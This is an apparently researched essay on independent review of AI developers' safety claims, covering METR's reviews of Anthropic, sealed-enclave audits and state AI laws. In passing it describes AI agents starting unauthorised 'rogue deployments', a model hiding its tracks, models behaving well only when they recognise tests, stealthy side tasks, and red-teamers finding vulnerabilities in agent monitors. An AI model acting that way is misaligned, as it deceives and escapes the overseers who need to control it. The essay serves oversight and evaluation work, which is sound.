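Anthropic redacted five passages from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR read all five. It objected to one label and thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage, but said the redacted material had little influence on its conclusions. Anthropic's private answers to more than two dozen questions seem to have mattered more. For instance, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power. It told METR that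 the scan had failed on 4% of them and that people had done a basic check to make sure these looked no more worrying than the rest. This and other private information led METR to downgrade a significant issue to a minor one.

Another answer concerned SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic said its experiments with the test had some methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's stealth, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in the report's other experiments. An outsider who learned this should also be slightly less confident that the interpretability work is sound.

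Readers can see where a report has been redacted, but they learn about private correspondence only if the reviewer mentions it. METR mentioned it, but said it had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave each piece of it out of the report. Even with a list of redactions, the public version would therefore have given readers an incomplete idea of what was missing.

Overall, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. Although METR had private access, it relied partly on public evidence. It would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

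METR also made its own influence easier to follow than in the pilot. In 2025, it had cut its list of significant issues from six to three and its list of minor issues from 17 to nine, partly because Anthropic had corrected the report before publication. For Opus 4.6, METR published separate reviews of the versions it received on 11 February and 3 March, and recommended the earlier review to readers. Readers can learn more about how careful a developer is from the mistakes in its draft than from a version that an outsider has helped correct.

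### Reviews of a conclusion and of the evidence for it

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, was its most critical verdict on an Anthropic document up to then. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The evidence included a survey of Anthropic staff about how they used the model, but not interpretability evidence. METR found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

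METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own evaluations supported it and there were no public reports of the model automating any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. METR again published reviews of both the original report and the corrected version it expected Anthropic to release.

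This distinction between a true conclusion and a well-supported one also applies to interpretability claims. A reviewer could find that a probe was badly made and still think the model safe for other reasons. If the reviewer published only "we agree that the risk is low", readers could reasonably be a little more confident in the conclusion, but they would not learn whether the probe should count as evidence in the next report.

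METR's review of 20 October 2026 was more closely related to interpretability, but METR had much less material to review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR changed none of its conclusions after Anthropic's comments.

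A reviewer who reads only the report can still usefully check its argument. Anthropic concluded that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment was "very unlikely" from four lines of support. Two of them, experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment, each made it "unlikely". The other two, experience with training processes designed to cause trouble and an analysis of how Anthropic had trained the models in question, each made it only "somewhat unlikely". Weaker assurances can legitimately be combined into a stronger one if they could fail independently. But if a model had learned to recognise tests and behave well in them, this could undermine both the alignment assessment and the reassuring experience with its predecessors. A reviewer with only the report can raise this problem but can't check whether a particular reading of test awareness was correct.

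### Four companies at once

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. They also shared unpublished information about what the models could do and how the companies monitored them. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it very hard to shut down.

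Raw chains of thought are more than customers usually see, but they are still text and have the limits of written reasoning. Some interpretability evidence did enter the discussion of the report. 80,000 Hours' article about it, *Landmark new METR report*, recounts a case in which a model hid its tracks. Features related to strategic manipulation became active as the model ran the clean-up commands, according to Anthropic's own description. Because the article is about an independent assessment, readers could easily assume that the assessors had checked this evidence.

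The companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They could, however, redact or anonymise unpublished information about themselves, or withdraw without public disclosure at any time before approving that information for release. Readers therefore know that four companies stayed to the end, but they cannot tell whether another took part and left.

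METR was unusually frank about how depending on good relations with the companies affected its work. It said it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the main question. Many careful authors would have cut such claims anyway, so readers can't tell how many METR would have kept if it hadn't needed the companies' cooperation again. One reader commented below the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

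### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The hardest test of confidential review so far concerned research speed rather than interpretability. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. The METR staff interviewed around fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and AI use.

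*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided AI is a plausible cause. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

METR could read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version put Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration at just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators in the same document, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

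The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate. But 1.2 and 1.97 are both less than 2, and a reader of the public version could not tell which was closer to that estimate. The reader would probably not have guessed that the company thought it might already have passed the threshold. This kind of omission is hard for outsiders to detect because every published word can be correct. An interpretability claim could mislead in the same way if, for example, a company wrote that a probe's score "did not exceed our threshold" when the score was 0.1% below it.

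In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's August report that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold already. METR would have had much less basis for saying so without access to the private version of the report.

The fuller assessment was harder for readers to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it found some redactions difficult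 to describe without revealing what they covered.

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Readers could best follow its analysis of scores on a combined benchmark, which gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covered uncertainty in each model's score but not the choices behind the analysis. According to Brinsa, other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

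On the public evidence, the acceleration might be slight or nearly threefold. An estimate of 2 relies heavily on METR's interpretation of the private evidence. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. The team was not unanimous, so even readers who are certain that METR is honest can't tell whether they would have agreed with the majority.

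Cotra's case for public evidence seems strongest here. Yet Cotra, who did not see the unredacted report, firmly concluded from the public one that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in its policy.

In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models. The redacted report was therefore good enough to inform a public argument about the policy, even if nobody outside could check the estimate behind it.

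AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before, leaving out the restriction to well-specified tasks. Anthropic has since declined a parliamentary request for the unredacted text, but accepted in the same letter that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

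A confidential review of interpretability evidence might need fewer redactions than a review of figures on what makes research faster, because a rival could learn much less from the false-alarm rate of a deception probe. But the review would be harder to carry out. METR could refit the trend in Anthropic's benchmark scores under different assumptions, since a score means much the same to anyone who has it. To reanalyze activations in a comparable way, METR would need the tool that interprets them and some way of knowing how often the tool is wrong.

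### What a reviewer may publish

In the approach to transparency it published in October 2026, METR seeks the right to disclose whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on what the company removed. METR had both rights in the November assessment. These disclosures do the company little harm because they don't reveal the removed information, and they keep readers from mistaking a heavily edited report for a complete one. In the four-company report, however, METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and companies removed a number of interesting supporting details without any notice to readers.

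A veto over publication is not clearly worse than a right to redact. Suppose a company commissions one review from an honest evaluator and can block it. If a favourable review appears, it is as strong as evidence as it would have been without the veto, because the evaluator would not have written it after finding a serious problem. The veto does harm when the company blocks a review that the public never knew about. It also allows a company to commission several reviews and publish only the most favourable. Announcing each review publicly when it starts would remove most of this advantage, because people would notice if the result never came out.

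Vetoes can also affect what an evaluator writes in the first place. METR conducted its 2025 review under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked the review before publication. The two organizations had an informal understanding that the check was for leaks, not conclusions, and Anthropic changed nothing. Such an understanding works well while both sides want it to, but it is least likely to hold in a dispute, when it would be most useful to readers.

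Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) describes different terms. The company has started giving a METR team employee-like access, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't make all the relevant information public because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does and to share evidence and reasoned conclusions with everyone else. The November assessment, most of which METR carried out before this announcement, shows that evaluators can share their conclusions but far less of the evidence behind them.

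### Who chooses and who pays

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November work, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026, so METR is unlikely to be short of money for its next review, but it will need access that only the companies can grant.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks real independence and holds no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

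METR's record partly answers the concern that it is too friendly to Anthropic. It has written that Anthropic's evidence did not support the company's conclusion and that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold, which an evaluator unwilling to offend the company would be unlikely to write. However, METR has generally ended up agreeing with Anthropic that the overall risk was low. We would expect this agreement if the risk was in fact low, but also if METR was too friendly, so it doesn't help decide between the two. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. METR can publish a criticism, but it can't require Anthropic to run an experiment, and during the November work Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

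Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, including holding no equity in the company. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others. More evaluators would help if they examined the same evidence, because readers could then see whether they disagreed. If each examines a different subject, each subject still has only one outside judge, chosen by the company. Independence is also harder to find in interpretability, because the people best able to find fault with a verbalizer may well have worked with those who built it.

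### Staff who can speak freely

Private interviews are one of the few ways to find out about results that a company left out. A researcher might mention a probe they tried and dropped, even if it doesn't appear in the company's documents. METR conducted one interview for its 2025 review and about fifteen in 2026. Reviewers of interpretability evidence could usefully ask researchers separately how many directions or probes they had tried and whether any result had surprised them.

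Confidential review depends on employees knowing what they may tell outside evaluators. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

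Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. A company needs rules about confidential information, and those rules apply to people who work on safety too. But the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If other employees became more cautious, reviewers would learn less from them, whatever the facts of the original case. A written statement of what staff may tell a named evaluator, agreed before the review and visible to both sides, would protect employees and make real breaches easier to identify.

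### Security and the chance to run something

An evaluator that holds a company's secrets also becomes a target for attackers. METR (2026) reported two security incidents earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a part of the network that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

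A company could reasonably refuse to send METR a copy of a verbalizer, since anyone who stole it would have something close to the model itself. Refusing to let METR use one on the company's own computers is harder to justify. For the November assessment, METR neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models. That was a sensible choice for a study of research speed, but the same lack of access would weaken a review of an interpretability claim much more.

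Outside evaluators have found many problems when developers let them test systems themselves. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, where one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research also found a number of vulnerabilities in three weeks. The evaluators probably would not have found these problems just by reading a description of the monitors. In an equivalent interpretability review, an evaluator would write its own prompts, choose the settings and see every score, including any for innocent prompts, which should produce none.

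The earlier example of a clean report from a probe that catches 95% of hidden objectives gives a rough idea of how useful this would be. The figures for each kind of review are assumptions and apply only if the reader fully trusts the reviewer.

| What the reviewer does | Chance the work is sound | Chance the developer is candid | How many times likelier a clean report is if there is no hidden objective |
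|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the developer's report | 95% | 95% | 7 |
| Also checks every run for results left out | 95% | 99% | 9 |
| Also re-runs the probe on new examples | 99% | 99% | 14 |

Reading the report adds little evidence for or against its claims unless the reviewer finds a mistake. In most of its reviews of Anthropic's safety arguments, METR has also used private questions and samples of data, but the evidence it lists for them includes no activation readings of its own. Employee-like access might change that. If it covers the verbalizer as well as the documents, an embedded evaluator could test a claim about a model's unstated awareness on conversations that Anthropic had not selected.

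## Re-running the measurement on a sealed model

An evaluator inside a company may be able to test the company's tools directly, but readers then have to trust that evaluator. An outsider could instead repeat a measurement on the real model while special hardware keeps the weights hidden, so the developer would never hand over the model. Two evaluators who distrusted each other could also run the same measurement and compare results. Engineers have demonstrated most of the parts, but not yet all of them together on a closed model.

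### How much access a reading needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the levels of access that later proposals build on. With black-box access, an auditor can only send prompts and read the outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of most current outside evaluations. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as activations or the probabilities of possible next tokens. White-box access is full access to the model. With "de facto white-box" access, the auditor can run any process on the model indirectly but can't copy its parameters. Outside-the-box access means access to information about the model, such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

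*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) simplifies this into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine access to the model with information about it.

| Access to the model | What the evaluator can do | What this allows for a reported reading | Level in Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read outputs | Check whether behaviour fits the reading | AL1, with minimal information |
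| Grey-box | See some internals as well | Score a probe, if activations are included | AL2, with substantial information |
| De facto white-box | Steer, compute gradients and fine-tune, without copying weights | Repeat almost any interpretability experiment | Close to AL3 |
| White-box | All of this, and copy the weights | Repeat it on the evaluator's own machines | AL3, with comprehensive information |

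In Casper and colleagues' comparison of techniques, copying the parameters is the only thing that requires full rather than de facto white-box access. A developer's wish to protect its weights is therefore no reason to rule out repeating its measurement.

Charnock and colleagues treat the time evaluators are given as a separate matter. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is little time to check whether another group's probe measures what it is supposed to. Apollo Research (2026) has since warned that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify rigorous claims about loss of control.

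### How to seal a model and still read it

The method relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which runs a computation on a processor without letting the machine's owner look inside. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages that nobody can forge. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops.

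According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, even the operating system can't read the enclave's memory, and the hardware disables debugging features such as breakpoints and traces. Reading activations is a kind of debugging, so the software that does it has to be inside the enclave from the start.

The developer and the evaluator also need to know what software is running. As each layer of software loads, the system computes the layer's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs a report of these hashes, called an attestation. Before releasing any data, they each compare the hashes with the ones they expect. They also make the chip include a fresh random number in the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

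A matching hash means little unless people know which program it belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore want anyone to be able to rebuild the software from public source code and get the same hash. The chip's lowest-level software is secret, so users have to trust Intel or AMD for it. Attesting the software doesn't by itself identify the model, so the attested program should also hash the weights as it loads them.

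The evaluator then needs a way to measure the sealed model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a standard interface that exposes "analytical signals" but not the raw parameters. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a similar system designed by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain. An evaluator can record activations, steer the model, compute gradients for its inputs, and see which of its specialised sub-networks handle each token.

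The evaluation also has to limit what leaves the enclave. Charnock and colleagues point out that even the probabilities a model assigns to its outputs can reveal its size and architecture. Activations contain far more information. If each activation is 6,000 two-byte numbers, recording one layer for 1,000 conversations of 500 tokens produces 6 gigabytes. If the probe runs inside the enclave and only one four-byte score per conversation leaves, the total is 4 kilobytes. Those scores are enough to measure the probe's error rates, but an evaluator would usually need to see more to learn why it made a particular error.

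The conference paper includes a controlled exit for data, meant to bound how much of the model someone could extract. So far that bound rests on analysis of possible attacks. The paper describes enclaves as ready for production, but it describes the measuring layer as a design not yet built or tested.

A natural language autoencoder would be harder to seal than a probe. The enclave would need to hold two large models, the original and the verbalizer. The verbalizer also outputs free text, which is hard to restrict without defeating its purpose. *Auditor in a box*, a forum post, suggests replacing the human go-between with a trusted language model inside the sealed environment. This could keep the verbalizer's text private, but outsiders would have to trust the language model's judgement instead.

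### What people have run so far

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test of a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The evaluator could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unreleased prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private set.

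*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements are particularly bad at protecting evaluators' secrets. This matters because a developer that has seen an evaluator's prompts can train a model to pass the evaluation.

The pilot gave black-box access, covering only prompts and outputs, with unusually good privacy. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that it also fell short of its design. Each side was supposed to let the other inspect its code, and to restrict any hidden parts to a list of operations that can't send data out. Rewriting Google's software to meet this rule would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted that some of it would run without inspection. Google also owned the model and ran the cloud, and its own services signed and verified the enclave's attestation report. There is no sign that anything went wrong,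 but readers would still have had to place a good deal of trust in Google.

Pour Demain's demonstration came closer to what a check on an interpretability claim requires. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, inside enclaves on eight Nvidia H200 processors and read the model's internals with vLLM-Lens, a free tool from UK AISI. The published account comes from Tinfoil, which provided the platform and has an interest in good results, but the figures are detailed enough to show where the overhead arises.

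Sealing slowed ordinary use of GLM-5.1 by 6.7% and use with vLLM-Lens by 33.4%. Normally, the software records the hundreds of operations needed to produce a token and replays them with a single instruction. The code that copies out activations can't run during a replay, so vLLM-Lens switches the recording off. The central processor then has to send every operation separately over an encrypted link. In a breakdown of the timings, switching off the recording was enough to raise the slowdown from sealing to 33.1%, and adding vLLM-Lens raised it only to 38.3%.

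These percentages compare a sealed run with the same run unsealed, so they leave out the slowdown from turning the recording off. In that breakdown, a job took 0.445 seconds in ordinary use and 2.168 seconds when it was both sealed and instrumented, nearly five times as long. That would be too slow for a commercial service but could be acceptable for an audit lasting a few days. The slowdown also depends on the job. *vLLM-Lens*, the developers' own account, reports that the tool was only about 20% slower than the standard software on a batch of 1,000 completions, without an enclave.

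| Demonstration | Model | Sealed? | Internals read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and Anthropic trial, 2024 | GPT-2, a small public model | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind pilot, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, closed | Yes | No |
| vLLM-Lens tests | Open models of up to 1 trillion parameters | No | Yes |
| Pour Demain demonstration, 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Yes | Yes |

To check Anthropic's reading of Mythos Preview this way, an outsider would need a closed model, a seal and access to the model's activations. None of these demonstrations had all three. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than the cost of computing does, so the main obstacle may not be technical.

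### One refusal claim, step by step

Seth and Sankarapu propose a protocol that uses an enclave to check a claim about a model's internals. It has six parts, P1 to P6. Nobody has yet reported running it. Their example is a model that refuses detailed help with making biological weapons. The numbers below are invented to show how such a check might go for a closed model with 70 billion parameters.

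Under P1, the developer must state a testable claim, including the context in which it applies. Here, the developer claims that the model reliably refuses requests for help with biological weapons in English-language chat. The verifier writes 400 prompts that the developer never sees. Half are requests for such help, and half are innocent questions about biology.

P2 requires three kinds of evidence besides ordinary refusal rates. The first is a probe that predicts from activations whether the model should refuse a prompt. The second is an activation-patching result, in which the developer names a set of components and says that refusals collapse without them. Activation patching tests whether a behaviour depends on chosen components by replacing their activations or knocking the components out. The third is a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to show that the probe's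 direction or the named components emerged during that training.

Under P3, the verifier or another independent body sets minimum results in advance. The two sides may agree on stricter minimums but not looser ones.

- The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95. With 200 prompts of each kind there are 40,000 pairs of one dangerous and one innocent prompt, and the probe has to give the dangerous one the higher score in at least 38,000 of them.
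- Knocking out the components has to change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations. Suppose the model refuses 96% of dangerous prompts on average, and the rate varies between batches of 20 with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The rate then has to fall by at least 6 points.
- The difference between the model before and after safety training has to be positive.

In P4, the verifier repeats the measurements inside an enclave, using the developer's published code and logging any departure from it. The probe ranks 38,600 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.965. Without the named components, the model refuses only 41% of dangerous prompts, a fall of 55 percentage points. Both results pass. But the verifier can't repeat the comparison with the model from before safety training, because the developer considers that model too commercially valuable to load.

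P5 caps the computing time, for example at the equivalent of one day on one H100 processor, and the verifier reports how much it used. The cap prevents the developer from inflating the cost and the verifier from searching indefinitely for faults.

P6 requires the verifier to publish a report whatever happens. The verdict here is "partially reproduced". A reader can conclude that the model refuses these requests and that the named components are responsible for much of that behavior. No outsider has confirmed that safety training produced the refusals.

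The example also shows how low some of the minimum results are. A 6-point fall in the refusal rate would have passed, but the model would still have refused 90% of dangerous prompts, so the components could hardly have been essential. An improvement of 0.001 after safety training would count as positive. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most of the cases that matter, so a verifier could reasonably insist on a minimum catch rate at a stated false-alarm rate. The verifier could also reasonably insist on a control that disables the same number of randomly chosen components.

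### What could still go wrong

Model size is less of an obstacle than it seemed in May. Seth and Sankarapu wrote then that enclaves could handle probes on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that full activation patching on models above 405 billion was out of reach for now, partly because sealed inference at that scale would cost too much. Pour Demain's demonstration, described in an account that appeared in June, used a model nearly twice that size. The demonstration doesn't show whether full patching is practical, because patching can take many more runs than a probe. The very largest models also need several machines working together. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes protection that extends to the links between processors, but Trask and colleagues still list large sealed clusters as future work.

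The time cap is more restrictive for a large model. The vLLM-Lens developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 examples with GLM-5, which is about the same size as GLM-5.1. This took under six minutes on 20 H100s, or about 1.9 H100-hours. If sealing adds a third to that, a verifier could repeat the run about nine times within one H100-day. That is enough to repeat a stated result with a few controls, but not to test a large model's layers one at a time. The cap is therefore better suited to confirming a claim than to finding problems the developer missed.

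The obstacle to giving outsiders access to the model from before safety training is mostly commercial. An enclave could hold that version as easily as the finished one, but comparing the two would show outsiders something about how the developer's training works. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) recommends that outsiders also examine versions from throughout training, the rewards used, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo thinks tests of the final version alone will not be enough to assess scheming. If it is right, even a perfect re-run on the finished model would leave out some of the most useful evidence.

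A developer might also train a model to pass. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for new security hardware, recommends hiding the test from the developer so that the developer can't train the model to behave safely only on those tasks. In Seth and Sankarapu's protocol, the prompts can stay secret, but the developer supplies the probe and so knows it. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer could shape a model to have a clear signal for the probe and a neat set of components to knock out, while something else controls its behavior in use. They ask for three kinds of evidence because faking all three is harder than faking one. Faking the evidence would be harder still if the verifier trained a second probe on its own examples and kept that probe secret.

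A result can also be reproducible but misinterpreted. The probe in the refusal example might detect the subject of dangerous biology and have little to do with the decision to refuse, yet still score well on the verifier's prompts every time. To tell which it detects, the verifier could add innocent questions that use alarming words, such as how a vaccine protects against anthrax, and dangerous requests in everyday language. Running the developer's code has a similar drawback, because any mistake in the code will also affect the verifier's result.

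The protocol is poorly suited to claims about hidden objectives. P1 requires that the verifier can determine whether a property holds on a set of test cases, and there is still no proper test set for strategic deception. Yet Seth and Sankarapu want evidence from a model's internals mainly for claims of this kind. The protocol may work best at first for claims about behaviors like refusal, where ordinary testing is already informative.

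The enclave used to seal the model can fail. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them serious, in Meta's system for processing private messages in enclaves. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, calls such technology very difficult to use securely. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, adds that designers have put speed ahead of resistance to physical attacks. This is particularly concerning when the enclave is in the developer's own building, because a developer with something to hide would have physical access to the hardware. For readers, a forged attestation would be worse than a leak of the weights. How much they must trust each party would depend on which of the conference paper's three possible arrangements for hosting and controlling the equipment is used.

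In the set-up that Trask and colleagues describe, whoever starts an enclave can also switch it off. If the developer starts it, the developer could stop a run it expected to go badly. The rule in P6 should therefore cover interrupted runs as well as finished ones.

### Whether the sealed model is the one people use

An attestation can show that a file of weights with a certain hash ran in the enclave, but not that the developer's customers get answers from the same file. McCann-Sayles and Verma's claim that auditors know they are testing the correct weights is true only if someone has already established which weights are correct. As a rough check, the verifier could send the same prompts to the sealed model and the public service and compare the answers, though a similar model might give similar answers.

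*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a better way to link the audited model to the one people use. After testing a model in an enclave, the auditor and the developer publish the attested result in a public register, where users can check that they are dealing with the audited model. The paper includes a working prototype on Amazon's enclaves. For the check to mean much, the service people use must also prove what it is running, for instance by running in an enclave itself. McCann-Sayles and Verma give 5–7% as the typical overhead for ordinary use, which would not make this impractical.

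Other methods of proving which model ran would rely less on chipmakers. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes checking a computation by repeating it on other hardware inside a guarded facility, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. A zero-knowledge proof would use mathematics alone to show that a stated computation produced a stated result, without revealing the weights, but it would not show what the reading meant. Charnock and colleagues include such proofs among the tools that could allow deeper access, but say that both the proofs and enclaves probably need to become more efficient at large scale before people can rely on them.

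Even if the hashes of the sealed and public models match, they will match only until the next update. Changing a single weight changes the hash, whether or not it affects the model's behaviour. Storing the weights with less precision, which seldom harmed Duan's probes, would also change the hash. The product may also have filters and instructions that the sealed model lacked, which could make it safer than the audit suggests. A developer could repeat a fixed set of measurements after each update in a few hours of computing time, provided it had settled the legal agreements and the code review once for the whole series of versions.

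## What laws, regulators and courts can accept

The main laws on advanced AI require developers to assess the dangers of their models and to publish or file something about the results. None requires developers to let outsiders repeat an interpretability measurement, even on sealed hardware. Developers can largely choose the evidence for their assessments, which may include readings of activations. How much anyone else can check therefore depends mostly on who can see the unredacted documents.

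### Who must show what to whom

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in certain ways, such as by evading its developer's control. When they deploy a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They can do this in a system card.

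The developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries under the state's public records law.

SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Martinez (2025) points out that the right to redact covers only published documents, but this doesn't help the Office of Emergency Services much, because the summaries it receives can leave out the method. The law gives no agency an express right to inspect the unredacted copy, though the Attorney General could presumably seek it in a lawsuit.

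The duty to keep records does not cover interpretability results that a developer never included in the document. If a developer runs five probes and writes about only one, the other four results are not redactions, so SB 53 does not require the developer to keep or mention them. The developer may not retaliate against an employee responsible for assessing safety risks who reports the omission to the Attorney General, provided the employee has reasonable cause to believe that it reveals a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law.

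An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the removal of this requirement among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The original bill would have let the state's Attorney General read a developer's unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In the final version, a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives developers' reports instead. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. The law firm Davis Polk says the new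 office will share enforcement with the Attorney General. The office can also make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it might later ask for more detail about methods.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the result. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the auditor must also have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

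This auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. So the auditor, whom the developer chooses and pays, sees more than the state's Attorney General.

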